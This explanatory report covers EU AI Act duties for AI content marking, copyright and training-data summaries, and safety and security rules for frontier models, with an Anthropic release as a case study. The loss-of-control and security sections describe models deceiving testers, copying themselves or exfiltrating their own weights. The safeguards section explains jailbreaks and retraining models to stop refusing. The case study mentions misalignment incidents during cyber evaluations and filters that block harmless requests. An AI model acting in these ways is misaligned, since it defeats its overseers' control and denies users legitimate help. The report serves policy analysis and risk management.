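The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June 2026, addresses these weaknesses by having signatories use at least two techniques, normally signed metadata and a watermark, with fingerprinting as an optional addition. Signatories also keep existing metadata on content that users feed into their systems, as far as technically feasible, and forbid users to remove it.

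The code's marking rules are looser for text. One technique is enough for free-form text, which can't carry metadata, and passages under 200 tokens (about 150 words) need no watermark. Many chatbot replies and most social media posts are shorter than that, so a large share of AI-written text may carry no embedded mark even when the provider follows the code fully.

Signatories must offer the public a detection tool, in principle free of charge. Smaller providers may charge users who make very large numbers of requests, but journalists, researchers and regulators always have free access. Fact-checkers have had to upload a picture to each company's detector separately. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example by adding a readable signpost to the content showing which detector to use.

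About 190 organisations had signed the marking code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). Its list later showed 95 signatories for the section on providers and 192 for the section on deployers, with many names on both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Meta, which had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models a year earlier. The marking code does not require a company to document how it trained its models, which may have made it easier to accept. According to PPC Land (2026), Meta still warned that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people", and Google raised similar worries about complexity.

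Some large companies are already converging on the same marking tools. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners for Google's watermark, SynthID. OpenAI combines SynthID with C2PA metadata and has extended both to audio, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In August, OpenAI planned to extend its marking to text as standards matured.

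The marking duty took effect before those standards were ready. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, while systems released since then have had to do so from the start. Wilson Sonsini point out that the extra four months applied only to machine-readable marking, so older chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since August. The deadline for a product is also separate from the one for its model, so a chatbot must already mark its output even if the model behind it is still in its transition period.

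The AI Office enforces Article 50 when the same company provides both the system and its model, and when a system is built into one of the largest online platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, including the Lyon firm's. Gao reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline had been August 2025. A company that hasn't signed the marking code must convince its national authority that its own methods are adequate. Until authorities settle on a common approach, one country could accept a weak text watermark that another would reject.

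## Copyright policy and the public summary of training data

Most of what a provider records about its training data stays confidential. Two other duties in Article 53 are meant to help rightholders, the people and companies that own the copyright in the works used to train a model. Article 53(1)(c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Article 53(1)(d) requires it to publish a summary of the training content. The provider does not have to ask permission or pay, because EU law already allows much of the copying that training involves unless a rightholder objects.

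### Copying for analysis, and the right to object

A developer has to copy web pages before it can train a model on them. Its crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads text and pictures, and other software then stores, filters and cuts them up. Rightholders can normally forbid others to copy their works, so the developer needs either a licence or a legal exception.

The exception, in the EU's copyright directive (Directive 2019/790), covers text and data mining, which is any automated analysis of digital text or data that yields information such as patterns and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries, museums and archives copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access, and rightholders cannot opt out. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies that mine for profit. They also need lawful access, and they may copy a work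 unless the rightholder has reserved it "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means", as quoted by W3C (2025), the main standards body for the web.

Websites usually reserve their rights with a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages to avoid. It is less clear whether an ordinary sentence in the terms of use also counts. In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled against a photographer whose picture the non-profit LAION had copied for an image dataset in 2021. The picture agency's terms banned automated copying, but the photographer had not shown that software at the time could interpret the ban. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thinks terms of use can be enough if current crawlers read them reliably. On both views, the answer depends on what software can read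 at the time, so terms that had no legal effect in 2021 could have one in 2026.

### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice add

Before the AI Act, a publisher had to go to court if a developer ignored its opt-out. Under Article 53(1)(c), providers must respect opt-outs to supply a model in the EU. They must have a policy for finding and honouring opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", and the Commission can fine providers that do not comply. The article does not give rightholders a new right to payment.

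The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice divides the duty into five measures. Under the first, a signatory sets out its copyright policy in a single document and makes named parts of its organisation responsible for it. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy but does not require this.

The second measure concerns lawful access. Signatories' crawlers may not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also avoid websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. This rule doesn't cover a pirate library that no authority has yet recognised as an infringer, though copying from it would still fail the directive's test of lawful access.

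The third measure covers opt-outs. Open Future (2026), a European digital policy group, divides it into two commitments. Signatories commit to using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to following other machine-readable protocols that come out of formal standardisation or are generally agreed after an EU-level process. The second commitment has had little content so far. The Commission consulted on candidate protocols and intends to publish a list and review it at least every two years, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which gives the technology industry's side, reports that the first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement and that the Commission postponed the second. The list does not appear to be out yet, so robots.txt is the only protocol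 the Code names.

The fourth measure covers the model's output. A model can memorise passages from its training data, especially those that appear many times, and repeat them on request. Signatories commit to proportionate technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright in this way. They might remove duplicates from the training data or compare answers with known texts before showing them. They also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation.

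Finally, signatories name a contact point and let rightholders file complaints electronically. They must handle precise and well-founded complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time". That standard is looser than the 14-day deadline for requests from companies that build on a model.

### How an opt-out gets lost

A local newspaper that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has to name crawlers one by one in its robots.txt file, because a rule against all crawlers would also block search engines. It can block the crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic and still miss those of a company it has never heard of.

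A shared signal may soon solve this problem. At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a single opt-out that a website can address to all AI developers (Cooper, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, 2026). Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* uses ordinary robots.txt rules under a new shared name, so the signal needs no new syntax. The document is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, and it has no official status there. Cooper thinks the signal may become the standard in practice anyway, since the largest companies have all promised to support it by 2027.

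The Porto newspaper would have to add the new rule itself. Sasson (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that nothing already in a robots.txt file counts as the shared signal, and that at the start of November none of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI yet honoured it. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the signal as voluntary and as an addition to the company's existing controls.

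Even a perfectly written opt-out from March 2026 does not affect copies that a crawler made of a newspaper's archive in 2024. Article 4 of the Copyright Directive lets developers keep lawful copies for as long as text and data mining requires, and the Code of Practice has no rule for deleting them when a site opts out later. A company could therefore train its next model on those copies, though it can choose to exclude them. The Swiss universities behind Apertus, an open model released in September 2025, applied recent robots.txt files to older crawls and removed pages whose sites had since opted out.

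A news aggregator may also carry the newspaper's articles under licence, and readers paste them into forums. Robots.txt applies to a website, not to a work, so the newspaper's rule has no effect on those copies. Photographs are copied even more freely. A photographer can write a reservation into the image file, but web platforms routinely strip out such data when they compress pictures, as the Disruptive Competition Project points out.

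Other organisations also sell or give away ready-made datasets. The Code's commitment on opt-outs covers crawling that a signatory does itself or has someone do for it. If the signatory downloads a collection that someone else assembled earlier, an opt-out has an effect only if the collector respected it. A draft of the Code included a commitment to make reasonable efforts to find out how others had gathered such data, but the final version left this out. The directive still applies to the signatory's own copy, and the signatory's general copyright policy has to address this, but the Code doesn't explain how.

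An opt-out can also fail after the developer has collected the pages. The shared signal restricts how pages are used, not whether they are collected, so a crawler that respects it may still download the newspaper's pages for another purpose. The developer then has to keep those pages out of the training data, and the newspaper can't see whether it does. If they end up in the training data, the developer may be unable to remove them from the finished model without retraining it. The public summary is the newspaper's best chance of learning about the mistake.

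### What the public summary reveals

The European Commission says the summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Providers must complete a form that the AI Office published on 24 July 2025, post it on their website by the day the model reaches the EU market, and update it at least every six months if they train the model on further data.

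The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) opens with general information about the provider, the model and the kinds of data. For text, the provider ticks one of three sizes, and the largest is anything above 10 trillion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have the same entry as one trained on 40 trillion. The second part goes through the sources:

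| Source of data | What the summary must include | What the provider may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest | the works inside them |
| Data licensed from rightholders | whether there are any, and the type of content | the licensors and the price |
| Other private datasets | names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the rest | the other names |
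| Web scraping | the crawlers, the period, the kinds of sites and the largest domains | smaller domains and all individual pages |
| Users' data | whether the provider used them, and from which services | the amount |
| Synthetic data | the marketed models that generated them | the generated data themselves |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data used for its type of content. The last part of the form covers the provider's measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

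The rule on domains matters most to website owners. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider must name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped two million domains must therefore list 200,000, while a start-up that scraped as many must list only 1,000. A start-up that scraped 8,000 must list 400.

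The Porto newspaper might well be on the large company's list, because it has thousands of articles and most websites are tiny. It would almost certainly be missing from the list of the start-up with two million domains. A freelance photographer with a small portfolio site would probably be missing from both. If the company got the newspaper's articles from a public dataset, the summary may list only the dataset.

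A listed domain is useful evidence that the provider copied something from the site, but the summary does not identify the articles. It also does not show whether the newspaper had opted out before the copying took place, since one entry can cover a collection period of several years. The newspaper's server logs may help, if it has kept them. If the domain is not listed, the provider may still have copied from the site.

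### How providers have filled it in

Little systematic evidence exists yet on how well providers complete the form. The Apertus developers published their EU summary together with the model, but their project is publicly funded and uses only openly available data, so they had little reason to withhold information. Commercial developers have more reason to do so, and the Commission could not enforce the duty against them until August 2026.

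The best broad figures cover transparency in general. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), Wan and colleagues graded leading developers on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed least about a group of subjects that included training data. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition added new criteria and new companies, so the fall doesn't prove that any one firm became more secretive. The index didn't grade companies on whether they followed the EU form, but it suggests that the new duty had not brought much openness in its first months. IBM's score suggests that a large commercial developer can disclose far more than most do.

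A provider can fill in every field of the form and still give weak answers. A "general description" of private datasets can be a sentence or a page. The European Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline", so providers may add detail, but few have a commercial reason to.

### Training outside the EU, and checks on individual works

Much of the copying for large models happens on servers in the United States, where American law governs it because copyright is territorial. Under Recital 106 of the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should nevertheless comply with the copyright duty, wherever the training took place. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol*, which describes another opt-out system, relies on this reading.

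Recitals can't create duties by themselves. On a narrow reading, Article 53(1)(c) only requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and that law does not cover copies made in Texas. On a broad reading, the EU is setting a condition for access to its market, much as it sets safety rules for toys made abroad. The broad reading fits the recital's aim of stopping companies from gaining an advantage by training where the rules are looser, and it fits the Code, which does not limit its measures to crawling inside the EU. But the broad reading would only help the AI Office act against the provider. To claim damages under EU law, the Porto newspaper would still need a court to accept that EU copyright covers the copying in Texas.

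At a hearing in March 2026, the Court of Justice asked whether Google's training abroad escapes the copyright rules, as Preiss (2026) reported for MLex. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, called one line of Szpunar's questioning at that hearing "particularly problematic". No judgment has settled the question.

Under recital 108, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published its summary, but it does not assess the training data work by work. That would hardly be feasible with trillions of tokens and countless owners. The Office can look into a provider whose crawlers ignore opt-outs in general, but it won't decide whether a particular article from a Porto newspaper was in the training set. The newspaper has to take that question to the provider in a complaint or to court.

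### The court cases

GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT could recite in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court found that both the memorised lyrics and the output infringed copyright, and that the German version of the mining exception did not apply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. In the court's view, the exception covers copies that a developer makes to analyse works, but storing a lyric in a model goes beyond analysis.

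The court's reasoning affects rightholders who never opted out. If the exception does not cover memorised works, the developer needs a licence for them regardless of what the website's robots.txt file contained. The Code's fourth measure would also be insufficient, because a filter that blocks lyrics in answers leaves the copy inside the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court recognised that developers can't easily remove training data from a model but still held them responsible for preventing further infringements.

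OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and it appears to remain undecided as of December 2026. The judgment is therefore not final, and the appeal court could refer questions to the Court of Justice.

That court already has its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google (C-250/25). Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and in the chatbot's answers. Its main example is an article about a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini's summary described a pool with exact dimensions that appeared nowhere in the article.

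Szpunar delivered his advice on 3 November 2026. He recommends that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles and training is not an "online use" of press publications, the only kind of use the publishers' right covers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he adds for completeness that the mining exception generally permits training. He is less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers, which he says can infringe if the chatbot got around a paywall or if they follow the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original.

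The judges are deliberating and have not set a date for their decision. They often follow an Advocate General's advice but don't have to. If they follow it here, they will leave the training questions unanswered. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, cautions that some of his views on them are provisional. His view and the Munich judgment can both be right, since a developer might be allowed to copy a song for training and still be liable if the model stores the lyrics.

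The public summary is supposed to ease problems such as Like Company's difficulty in showing that Google had used its articles. The events in that case date from 2023 and 2024, before any provider had to publish a summary. A publisher in the same position today could at least look for its domain in the summary's list.

### What rightholders and developers dispute

In July 2025 a coalition of European organisations of authors, performers and publishers called the Code, the guidelines and the template a "missed opportunity". They complain that the summary gives a rightholder too little information to prove that a provider used a particular work. Providers reply that a full inventory would expose trade secrets, and they have partial support in recital 107, under which the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. But trade secrecy is a weak reason for refusing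 to tell a newspaper whether the provider used its site. A search page where owners could look up their own domains would address most of the complaint, but the template does not require one.

Some critics doubt that opting out gives publishers any power. Szpunar's advice assumes that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that no competition authority has found that they can. Google's settings support the objection somewhat. Sasson notes that Google's opt-out covers both training and the use of a site's content in Gemini's answers, so a publisher that refuses training also loses visibility in the Gemini apps. It keeps its place in Google Search. Microsoft lets sites decide on training and use in answers separately, so Google combines them by choice rather than technical necessity.

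GEMA has more bargaining power than a local newspaper because it represents so many writers. It has offered AI companies a licence since September 2024, but GEMA says OpenAI showed "a general unwillingness" to take it up. If the Munich judgment survives the appeal, OpenAI will have more reason to negotiate.

Developers mainly complain about the lack of a common standard. OpenAI told the British government that this had caused uncertainty in the EU for companies and rightholders, PYMNTS reported. Giuseppe Abbamonte, who heads media policy at the Commission, has called the missing standard "the primary hurdle", according to LexisNexis. The two sides want different solutions. The Disruptive Competition Project wants the Commission to leave the matter to bodies such as the IETF, and argues that none of the seven systems under discussion is fit for purpose. It considers robots.txt the only mature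 option. Robots.txt suits a newspaper with its own website far better than a photographer whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's sites. A standard that relied on data attached to the picture would help the photographer, but only if platforms stopped removing that data.

Another defence is that training does not copy works. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, argue that a model encodes statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. Szpunar disagrees to the extent that training involves acts of reproduction, and the Munich court found copies in a model. Bonadio and Guadamuz would welcome more empirical evidence. Their argument is weaker for famous lyrics, which a model can repeat, than for most text, which it cannot.

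Developers could also object that opt-outs will leave Europe with worse models. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without pages whose owners had opted out. The models' general knowledge was almost the same, but leaving out major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The result suggests that developers can do without most opted-out pages and may need to buy licences from a few specialist publishers, though the effect could be different for frontier models, which are far larger.

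## Extra duties for the most capable models: risk assessment, safeguards and security

Documentation, copyright and training summaries concern providers of ordinary and frontier models alike. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*:

- to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
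- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks.

The article sets out these duties in fewer than 200 words and does not define acceptable risk or adequate defence. The Code of Practice's 40-page Safety and Security chapter turns the duties into a procedure. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that drafted the chapter.

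### The framework

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it manages systemic risk across its models. The Framework covers how much risk the company will accept, which safeguards it will add as models become more capable, and who is responsible for what. It also states whether governments or other outsiders influence release decisions. For each main risk, the company estimates when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, which gives the AI Office some warning.

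The company must approve the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. Since providers normally have to notify the Commission before a large training run begins, the Framework should exist while the model is still in training. After release, the company reviews the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate.

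Companies can start from a public-domain template released by METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models. The template is based mainly on the Code, but METR cautions that it may not fully comply.

During training, the company runs quick tests at points set in advance, such as each time the training compute doubles. It carries out the full assessment before release and repeats it if later events undermine the result.

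### The four risks every signatory must examine

Signatories must examine four risks for every model, even if they expect to find little.

The first risk is that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident with such materials. It can enable people who previously lacked the skill to make a weapon, or help experts make a more destructive one. A model could help a lot by working out why a particular laboratory procedure keeps failing, but it adds little by repeating textbook material that a determined person could already find.

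Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It can happen without a malicious user. A model might pursue goals its developers did not intend, deceive the people testing it, copy itself to other computers or build further AI systems on its own. A provider therefore has to study what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure such as power grids. A model can contribute by finding flaws in software, writing exploits (programs that take advantage of those flaws) or running many attacks at once. Defenders want much the same abilities, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it, so it is hard to block cyber offence without also blocking useful work.

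Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. The chapter focuses particularly on long conversations and on people who don't realise that someone is using a model to influence them. This is probably the hardest of the four risks to measure, because it is much less clear how to check whether a thousand conversations have changed an election than whether an exploit works.

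Signatories must also look for other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. The chapter lists examples to consider, including discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. The provider judges whether such a risk meets the definition, so it can conclude that only the four compulsory risks apply.

### Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

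For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks. The provider tests the model and gathers evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as records of past attacks and interviews with security experts. The provider then traces the steps between the model's abilities and the harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

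The estimate can be a range of probabilities and of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". Numbers would be easier to compare, but for an attack that has never happened, they might make a guess look more precise than it is.

The provider compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will take, and that tiers simplify matters by setting clear points where stronger precautions begin.

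Suppose a provider sets its top cyber tier at completing half the steps of a simulated attack on a well-defended network, and its new model completes 42%. The chapter requires a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail, but does not fix the size of that margin. If the provider's earlier tests underestimated what users eventually got out of its models by up to 10 percentage points, the new model could be at 52%, and the provider should treat it as having reached the tier.

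A provider can still release a model that reaches a high tier, but only if it has the safeguards it assigned to that tier and shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. Otherwise it may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

A provider does not need an outside evaluation before releasing a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies if the provider foresees no materially different way for harm to happen, the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the provider knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must normally have been through the full procedure, but a model that was on the market before July 2025 can also be used if the provider knows it well and has no reason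 to think its risks unacceptable.

### Safeguards

The chapter lists examples of safeguards but does not require any particular one. The safeguards a provider chooses must be appropriate to the risk and to how it distributes the model, and robust enough to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

Some safeguards change the model. The provider can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the finished model to refuse certain requests. Training a model to refuse takes few resources and works well against casual misuse, but a prompt written to get around the refusals, called a jailbreak, can make the model answer anyway.

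Filters work outside the model. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, scans what the user sends or what the model produces and blocks anything it flags as dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests still lets through 100 out of 10,000, and an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. Monitoring can catch some of these attackers, because 50 blocked attempts from one account are suspicious even if the 51st succeeds. The provider can then close the account and use what it learned to improve the filter.

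Staged access limits who can use the model at first. A provider might start with vetted security firms and open the model to the public only after seeing how those firms use it. The provider loses customers by doing this, and staged access relies on the vetting.

A provider has considerably fewer of these options once it publishes the weights, because users can then run the model without filters or monitoring and can often retrain it to stop refusing requests. The chapter does not forbid open release, but it lists this kind of retraining as an attack that safeguards must withstand, and it gives delaying publication of the weights as an example of staged access. A provider would struggle to justify ever publishing the weights of a model that is dangerous without its safeguards.

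### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open model. Signatories must therefore set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers their defences should stop.

The chapter describes in detail one kind of attacker, a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders, from a disgruntled researcher to an industrial spy hired there. AI models count as possible insiders too, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

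The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million. It requires the goal to cover "other expected threat actors" and to reflect the model's current and expected capabilities. A company with one of the world's best hacking models could hardly argue that no government would want to steal it, but the chapter initially leaves that judgement to the company.

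The required measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments for running models. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

Limiting how much data can leave the servers is a simple way to slow the theft of a model's weights, because the weights are large. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes. If the system lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief using that route needs 81 days to copy the whole model, which gives the security team much longer to notice. Ordinary text answers take up very little space, so the limit need not affect users much.

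A model is exempt from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The commitments also end once the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Both rules are sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

### The Model Report

The provider must normally give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it releases the model. The main part of the report is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

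The report also includes all the test results relevant to the risks, an explanation of how the provider got them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use the samples to see whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly designed test. The provider compares the risk with and without its safeguards, describes the safeguards' known limitations, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

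Under the Code, the AI Office does not approve the report before release and may receive it on release day. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly supplies an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore first read the full evidence after millions of people have started using the model.

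Providers must update the report when something seriously weakens their justification, such as a new tool that makes the model more capable or an incident with a similar model. They must normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### A model that can help with cyberattacks

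Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates most of these steps. Any Model Report on it is confidential, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public account of the model's tests and safeguards, gives much of the same kind of information. The card names Anthropic's Irish subsidiary as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

Anthropic already had a written framework with tiers. According to Anthropic's summary, the Frontier Compliance Framework it published to meet a Californian law covers cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The summary does not mention harmful manipulation, which a framework for the EU must also cover.

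The cyber risk was easy to identify. ITPro reported that in April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners, including Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. The new model scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview in cyber tests, and far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as exploit development. In its launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that models of this class could substantially help malicious users.

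Anthropic responded by releasing the same weights in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, to a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software, and released Fable 5 to the public with filters. According to SC Media, the filters work in two stages. The first screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while working, for signs of misuse, and a classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. If the classifier finds a prohibited cyber task, Opus 4.8, which has weaker hacking skills, answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

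Anthropic deliberately made the filters cautious, so harmless requests sometimes trigger them. A programmer trying to secure a website may therefore get help from the weaker model when the stronger one would have been more useful.

Anthropic's own staff and outside testers then attacked the safeguards, and the company concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The case for a general release depends heavily on that finding. If someone published a reliable way past the classifiers, Fable 5 would immediately become much more dangerous, even with no change to the model. Under the Code, a provider should list such an event among the conditions that would invalidate its justification. Theft of Fable 5's weights would have a similar effect, because Mythos 5 has the same weights.

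Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates the release to 9 June. Within a week, the US administration had restricted access to both models for users outside the United States, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026). The American decision was separate from the EU procedure, and it shows that Europeans can lose access to a model for reasons unconnected with the provider's risk assessment or the AI Office's view of it.

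In the system card for the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", explaining that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain. The Code's update rules are meant for revisions like this, but an outsider can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

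### Who sets the limits, and who checks?

EU officials say the Act is strong enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026). Critics reply that a company decides how much risk is acceptable, runs most of the assessment and reports on itself, while it has billions of euros at stake in the result.

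Anthropic's treatment of biological weapons shows how much can depend on that choice. The company judged that Mythos 5 had reached its tier for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not its tier for novel ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic was open about its doubts, but it both defined the tiers and decided which ones the model had reached. A competitor could define its tiers differently, or not disclose that a judgment was close.

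CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that requiring companies to set their tiers in advance offers some protection, because it makes the tiers harder to relax when a valuable model is ready. But this protection is limited. A company may approve its Framework as late as two weeks before release. It can also change its tiers later if it records the reasons and sends the AI Office the new version, so there would be a record if it raised its limits just before a launch.

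The chapter also tries to make the company's internal checks more independent. In one accepted arrangement, a board committee oversees systemic risk, and an executive who does not also run research or products monitors it. This should help honest managers resist pressure from colleagues, but it does little if the whole leadership wants to release the model.

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about things like compute and test results. They also want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to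 fines and removal from the market.

The AI Office has few people for such work. Before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. They have to deal with several frontier developers that release new models every few months. Independent checks could reduce their workload. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and 98% thought them technically feasible. The Code requires outside evaluators in many cases, but the provider appoints them.

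The usual defence of letting providers set their own levels is that limits written into law would soon be out of date. Anthropic stressed the need for flexibility when it announced that it would sign the Code, because AI "moves fast". The compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP supports this argument because better algorithms have weakened it within a few years. A legal limit based on a particular hacking test could become outdated even faster. Models might soon exceed it without being especially dangerous, or developers might train them to stay just below it. The Code avoids this problem for methods by requiring providers to use at least the state of the art, so the standard rises as testing improves.

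Flexibility is a good reason to keep test scores out of the law, but not to let each company decide how much danger the public must accept. The Commission could set a minimum standard for outcomes, for instance that no generally available model may enable an untrained person to shut down a hospital network, and let companies choose and update the tests. Such a rule would still need interpretation, but it would give every provider the same starting point.

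The flexibility argument is even weaker against the letter's call for verification, because officials can check a company's compute records or repeat its tests regardless of who set the limits. Verification also seems the more urgent of the two reforms, since even a company with sensible tiers can make mistakes in its tests. It requires staff and computing capacity more than new law.

### Providers that have not signed

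Under Article 55(2), providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" with the four duties, unless they follow a harmonised standard. The European Commission expects their measures to be adequate, effective and proportionate.

Meta does not have to call its documents a Framework or a Model Report, or copy the Code's tiers. It would still have to show how it identifies systemic risks, what it found in testing, why its safeguards are enough, how it handles incidents, and which attackers its security can withstand.

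Some companies are better prepared for these duties than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared leading developers' policies with the Code and listed a Frontier AI Framework for Meta, but no equivalent for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A published framework isn't enough, because the Commission also needs evidence about the particular model. A developer of open models also has to explain why the risk would remain acceptable without the safeguards, since it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

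## The tests a provider must run, and the outside evaluators it must admit

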